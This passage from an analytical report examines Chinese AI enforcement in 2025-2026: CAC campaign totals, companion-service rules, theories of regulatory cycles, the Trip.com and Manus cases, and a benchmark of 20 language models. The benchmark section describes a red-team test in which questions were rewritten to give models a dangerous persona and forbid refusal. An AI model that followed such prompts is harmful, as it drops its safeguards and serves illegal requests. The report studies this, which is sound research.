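Two days after the ByteDance announcement, the CAC publicly launched a second AI campaign, lasting four months. It again checked whether models were registered and their training data secure. New targets included distorted versions of literary classics and "digital swill", meaning muddled, low-grade AI content, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase also covered data poisoning, which means planting misleading material where AI models will pick it up.

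The CAC published the first-phase results on 6 July 2026, and all three main totals were several times those of 2025.

| First phase | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products acted against | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | about 4 times |
| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | about 6 times |
| Accounts acted against | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | about 7 times |

The CAC also reported that nine open-source datasets were removed and more than 1,300 AI goods were taken off sale. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) describes all 14,000 products as removed and all 26,000 accounts as blocked, but the Chinese original again uses the vaguer verb *chuzhi* for both.

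The longer phase in 2026 explains only a little of the increase. If each count runs from 30 April to the day of publication, the 2026 phase was about a third longer, but the daily rates still rose roughly threefold for products and fivefold for content and accounts. The wider scope could explain more. In 2026 officials looked for additional offences, and the CAC opened a national page where the public could report them.

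The number of AI products also grew, though nobody has a good count. Filed services roughly doubled, from 611 at the start of November 2025 to 1,245 a year later, while the number of products acted against rose fourfold. But many of the campaign's targets were probably agents and small apps that never appear on the filing list. China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier, according to official figures in Thai PBS's *China mandates “AI-Generated” labels to mitigate risks* (2026). If agents and small apps multiplied about as fast over the following year, a product's risk of attracting the regulator's attention may hardly have changed.

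Outsiders cannot calculate a rate of violations without knowing how many products officials inspected. They also cannot tell what share of offenders the CAC caught, so the 14,000 products could be most of the illegal ones in China or a tiny fraction. An independent yearly check of a random sample of apps and posts would give much better estimates of both than the totals do. The reports also do not show whether offenders return. If the owner of a closed account opens another and loses that too, the CAC counts two accounts, so a rising total could mean that the penalties do not deter people.

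Second-phase results followed on 2 September 2026. Officials had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents these as results of the whole campaign, but they must cover the second phase alone, because the first phase had already produced higher totals for content and products. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, lists the two sets separately. The shift from products to accounts matches the second phase's renewed focus on users.

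Shanghai reported removing 1.74 million posts and penalising over 4,200 accounts in about the first month of that phase, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). That is twice as many posts and three times as many accounts as it reported in spring 2025, though the list of offences was different.

The CAC's September examples were social media accounts that had used AI to copy the faces and voices of public figures, and websites and platforms that had hosted AI agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue, or other content harmful to minors.

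The campaign reports mostly describe large companies as helping with enforcement. According to the CAC's July statement, Huawei's app store checks whether AI apps have completed filing and whether they add labels, DeepSeek screens its training data for malicious samples, and the developer MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. By September, according to Xinhua, ByteDance and Alibaba had tightened their review of training data and output for Doubao and Qwen. Regulators treated companies of this size as the problem during the platform crackdown, but in these campaigns they rely on them to find and remove other people's violations. The campaign totals therefore partly measure how diligently the platforms work.

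### Companion services that closed before any reported penalty

Some of the year's largest changes came through new rules, which a count of penalties would miss. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors or encourage emotional dependence in anyone, and must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use (Roeingh, *Love, Simulated*, 2026). Fines normally range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

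The rules took effect on 15 July. Alibaba ended Qwen's companion service that day, and Tencent had closed Yuanbao's on 30 June. Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to Maoxiang, one of the three ByteDance products the CAC had penalised in April.

Fines of this size cannot have worried such companies much, but regulators can also suspend a service. The line between a companion and an ordinary assistant is vague, so closing the feature may have seemed safer than arguing over which it was. Roeingh regards the shutdowns as enforcement of the rules, although the companies acted without any reported penalty. Within days, millions of users lost access to AI characters, some of which they had talked to for years.

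## Whether enforcement eased: official totals and three explanations

Besides reporting on its campaigns against AI misuse, the CAC publishes annual totals for all internet enforcement by its offices, usually in January or February of the following year. These totals go back to the platform crackdown and give a different impression from the campaign reports. In 2025, the year of the first AI campaign, officials summoned a third fewer operators than in 2022 and issued three quarters fewer warnings.

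### The yearly totals

The 2020 figures come from Xinhua's *China shuts down 18,489 illegal websites in 2020* (2021), the 2022 figures from Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023), the 2024 figures from the law firm DLA Piper, and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

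| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators summoned for regulatory talks | – | 8,608 | 11,159 | 5,811 |
| Operators warned | 4,551 | 6,767 | 4,046 warned or fined | 1,646 |
| Operators fined | – | 512 | included above | 521 |
| Operators suspended | – | 621 | 585 | – |
| Apps removed | – | 420 | 200 | – |
| Websites closed or stripped of their licence | 18,489 | 25,233 | 10,946 | – |

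Talks rose by 30% between 2022 and 2024, then fell by 48% in one year. The number of fined operators hardly changed. For 2024, Xinhua's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025) also gives only a combined figure for warnings and fines. Adding the two categories for 2022 and 2025 allows a rough comparison, with totals of 7,279 in 2022, 4,046 in 2024 and 2,167 in 2025. The 2022 and 2025 totals may count some operators twice because they received both a warning and a fine, but at most about 500 in either year, far too few to explain the fall.

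Officials gave many fewer warnings but fined about as many operators as before. They issued six fines for every hundred talks in 2022 and nine in 2025. Perhaps regulators now concentrate on serious cases. The CAC's 2022 draft procedures also spare minor first offenders, so local offices that followed them would give fewer warnings even without cutting inspections.

Comparable totals for 2021 and 2023 are harder to find. For 2021, the state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported only the results of the Qinglang campaigns, which removed more than 22 million posts and 2,160 apps and closed 3,200 websites. *Websites, apps penalized for misconduct* (Jiang, 2023) covers the first quarter of 2023, when officials summoned more than 2,000 operators for talks and closed some 4,200 websites. At that rate, there would be about 8,000 talks in the full year, close to the 2022 level, but campaigns make enforcement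 uneven over the year, so the actual total may differ.

The categories also differ between sources. The English report for 2022 describes the 8,608 operators as "investigated" rather than summoned, which is probably a loose translation. In July 2024 a deputy director of the CAC announced that the agency had shut over 4,800 websites and platforms in the past year, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace environment improves amid intensified efforts* (2024). The total for calendar 2024 is more than twice that figure, and the first quarter of 2023 alone had nearly that many closures, so the official was presumably counting something narrower.

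The totals cover everything the CAC polices online, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI. The 2022 announcement mentions illegal information posted by shops on the online marketplace Taobao, fines for the social networks Weibo and WeChat, pornography, and the Didi case. Didi's fine of 8 billion yuan counts as one of the 512, just as a fine of a few thousand yuan for a small website would. By 2024 the totals certainly included AI cases, since DLA Piper lists failure to file AI models among that year's main violations, but the CAC does not publish their share.

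The totals limit how many AI cases can have ended in formal penalties. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in about seven weeks. In all of 2025, they issued 2,167 warnings and fines for every kind of online offence. Unless many of the products shared an operator, more than a third of them cannot have led to even a warning. The share was probably higher, since the total also covers offences unrelated to AI, so the campaign probably worked largely through removals and informal corrections.

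### Cycles, confidence or a response to problems

Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI rules are much more lenient than they look. In her account, regulators answer to the top leadership, so they do very little while the leadership favours an industry or its wishes are unclear. Once it signals a tightening, every agency wants to prove its loyalty, and together they do too much. Bad news travels slowly up the hierarchy, so leaders learn late about both the original problem and the damage caused by the crackdown, and each time they reverse course abruptly. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published as *How China Regulates Tech*, she sums this up as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. By fragility she means that well-intentioned measures backfire. For example, SAMR's one-sentence announcement that it was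 investigating Alibaba cut the company's share price by more than 13% the next day.

Zhang puts AI in the lenient phase of this cycle. The state has little reason to be strict because it makes policy for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products. American chip restrictions and the slump of 2023 gave it even less reason, and the harms of AI had not yet threatened social stability. She thinks the Interim Measures do very little to protect the public and serve mainly to signal to companies and officials that the leadership wants AI to grow. She predicted in 2024 that regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". In Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she warns that this leniency could lead to a regulatory crisis later. Her account implies that regulators would treat AI developers mildly in 2025 and 2026, unless a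 disaster led to a sudden rush of harsh measures.

The leniency was for domestic developers, and her own paper shows that it had limits from the start. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT, and that summer Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

Singer and Sheehan also describe cycles, but they think the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy can withstand it, and loosens control when both technological confidence and the economy are weak. During the crackdown, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. After ChatGPT's release, confidence fell, the economy weakened and the rules softened. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence, but the economy remained weak, with venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups falling by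 almost half in the first quarter of that year. It was the first time since 2017 that one factor was strong while the other was weak.

This theory explains why the same government could fine Alibaba in 2021 and court AI companies in 2023. It is less exact about timing, since regulators stopped Ant's listing in November 2020, when the economy was already recovering but grew by only 2.3% for the year. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the theory gives no clear forecast for 2025 and 2026. They expected more control if the economy improved, but saw early signs of more control even without an improvement.

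In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) argues that regulators do not follow a cycle but wait until a use of AI causes visible concern, write a narrow rule for it and build the next rule on the last. The rules covered recommendation algorithms first, then deepfakes, generative AI, labels for AI-generated content and finally AI companions. This account explains the order and content of the rules, which both theories of cycles leave largely unexplained. It implies that 2025 and 2026 should bring a steady series of new rules and enforcement drives, each aimed at a recent problem, with no general crackdown or retreat.

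### Testing them against the totals and campaigns

The yearly totals do not follow either cycle closely. Talks increased between 2022 and 2024, when regulators were easing off according to both theories, and nearly halved in 2025, when DeepSeek's success should have made the leadership more willing to tighten. The fall in 2025 is consistent with Angela Zhang's lenient phase. Singer and Sheehan could attribute it to the weak economy, but their theory includes two causes with opposite effects on enforcement, so it can explain a rise as easily as a fall. Most of the cases behind the totals probably have nothing to do with AI, so the totals are a poor test of all three explanations.

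The AI campaigns are more informative. They grew severalfold between 2025 and 2026 without any obvious disaster to trigger them, which does not fit well with a theory of leniency followed by sudden overreaction. Angela Zhang gave a partial answer when she told Hendrix that the CAC has always been strict about online content, so a drive that mostly removes posts and small apps need not mean that the state has turned against the AI industry. The known penalties for ByteDance's unlabelled content were mild, which supports her point.

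The campaigns fit Zhang Linghan's account better. Their targets changed with the technology, from undressing tools in 2025 to the poisoning of training data in 2026, and the rules on AI companions followed the same pattern. But the account is hard to refute, because almost any new rule responds to some visible problem. It also doesn't explain why the generative AI rules were softened between April and July 2023. The risks of chatbots did not shrink in those months, but companies and economic officials applied considerable pressure.

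### The fine for Trip.com

Competition law allows a closer comparison with the crackdown, because SAMR recently applied the same law to conduct much like Alibaba's. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Trip.com Group, which runs Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. On 25 July it announced a penalty of 5.179 billion yuan ($765 million), including a fine of 3.521 billion and 1.658 billion in confiscated gains. According to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026), Trip.com had used its control over which hotels customers see to push some hotels into exclusive agreements and make them offer their lowest price on the internet. Trip.com also had to refund 122 million yuan that it had deducted from hotels.

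The total is less than a third of Alibaba's penalty, but relative to the company's size, SAMR was harsher on Trip.com in 2026 than on Alibaba, its most famous case of the crackdown. *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (Chen, 2026) gives Trip.com's 2025 revenue as 62.4 billion yuan, so the fine alone was about 5.6% of a year's revenue, compared with 4% for Alibaba. The real difference is probably larger, because Trip.com's revenue includes business abroad, whereas SAMR measured Alibaba's fine against sales in China.

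One case cannot show whether antitrust enforcement overall is as intense as it was. In 2021 SAMR handled 176 antitrust cases and imposed 23.6 billion yuan in fines, according to MLex's *China's SAMR releases antitrust enforcement, merger review achievements in 2021* (2022). Alibaba's fine made up 77% of that sum, so the yearly total depends mostly on whether SAMR finishes a very large case that year.

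Officials present the Trip.com decision as routine. Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) quotes the People's Daily describing it as a landmark in "normalized antitrust regulation". The course of the case supports this. Hotels complained in 2025, SAMR investigated for six months, and other agencies did not reportedly rush in as they did after Ant's failed listing. That looks more like the problem-solving Zhang Linghan describes than the start of another crackdown. But SAMR also found that the abuse had gone on since 2020. It punished Alibaba for similar conduct in 2021 but took five more years to penalize Trip.com, the kind of delay Angela Zhang describes.

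The case also shows how much regulators can do about algorithms without using AI rules. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) thought the case extended antitrust scrutiny from explicit exclusive contracts to algorithms and traffic-allocation systems that can have the same effect.

### DeepSeek's staff and the sale of Manus

The state has been stricter about who may hire or buy China's AI developers. Besides screening DeepSeek's investors, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, according to Singer and Sheehan. The employees who reportedly handed in their passports did so because they had information that could count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan treat these measures as the clearest early sign that the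 state was tightening control again because it had become more confident. But they already knew of the measures when they wrote, so the measures helped form their theory and cannot also be used to test it.

The Manus case came later and is a better test. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until 2025, when it laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. The move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation soon after the announcement, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after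 China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

In the spring of 2026 the NDRC, the economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus on national security grounds. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again. It also told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since the day of the sale, citing unspecified regulatory requirements (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). China Daily described the reversal of such a prominent international deal as rare (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

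The order was harsher than any penalty the CAC is known to have imposed on an AI developer. It came from the agency whose rising influence Singer and Sheehan had linked to a more growth-friendly approach, and it applied to a company that had already left China. Founders who hoped to move abroad and then sell to a foreign buyer now have to consider that Chinese regulators may intervene. That risk could discourage investment when start-ups already struggle to raise money.

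The Manus case fits Singer and Sheehan's theory fairly well, since the leadership tightened control over a valued technology despite a weak economy. But a government that feared falling behind would also want to keep the United States from getting its best engineers and products, so the case can't show whether confidence or rivalry with the United States was the cause. It also isn't evidence that officials have become stricter about what AI systems do, because a state can keep foreign buyers away from its AI companies and still treat those companies leniently at home. Both policies would help it build a strong domestic industry.

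### A test of 20 language models

All the figures so far count what regulators did, but it would be more useful to know whether AI systems comply with the rules as a result. In September 2026, Cui, Fang and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai published *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, a test of 20 language models, nine Chinese and eleven foreign. They asked the models 2,303 questions in Chinese. Of these, 2,100 came from an existing safety test based on the filing standard's categories, and legal scholars wrote the other 203 about the Chinese constitution. A panel of three AI models judged each answer by majority vote, after corrections from legal experts. On a sample of 249 answers, the panel agreed with the majority of three human experts 98.8% of the time.

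Five of the eleven foreign models met the compliance threshold. Anthropic's Claude-4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above the 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3, the best-known Chinese model in the published scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 95.7%. Some Chinese models scored lower, including a small DeepSeek model at 86.4% and Yi-34B, released before the first filing standard, at 73.2%.

The Chinese models' high scores are not good evidence that filing and enforcement work, because Claude and ChatGPT also scored well. Neither is officially available in China, so their developers had no filing to pass. Their high scores must come from something else, most likely the ordinary safety training that teaches models not to help with crime, discrimination or fraud. Chinese developers have their own reasons to train models this way, and their models might have scored nearly as well without the CAC.

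The scoring also favors cautious models, because refusing to answer a borderline question usually counts as complying. Cui and colleagues attribute some models' high compliance to such refusals. This makes it easier for a foreign model to score well without having learned anything about Chinese rules. The filing standard also limits refusals, but a compliance score alone does not show whether a model would meet that limit.

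Two results do suggest that regulation had an effect. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and "core socialist values", where general safety training helps least, and narrow on commercial offences. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues rewrote questions to give the model a dangerous persona and forbid it to refuse. The Chinese models' average compliance fell from 97% to 91%, while the foreign models' fell from 89% to 61%. Chinese developers have evidently worked harder on the questions that matter to the CAC.

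Even so, the test cannot separate the effect of the threat of penalties from that of the filing requirement, or either of them from the effect of Chinese training data. Comparing the same model before and after its filing, or the version a company offers in China with the one it offers abroad, would come much closer to separating these effects.
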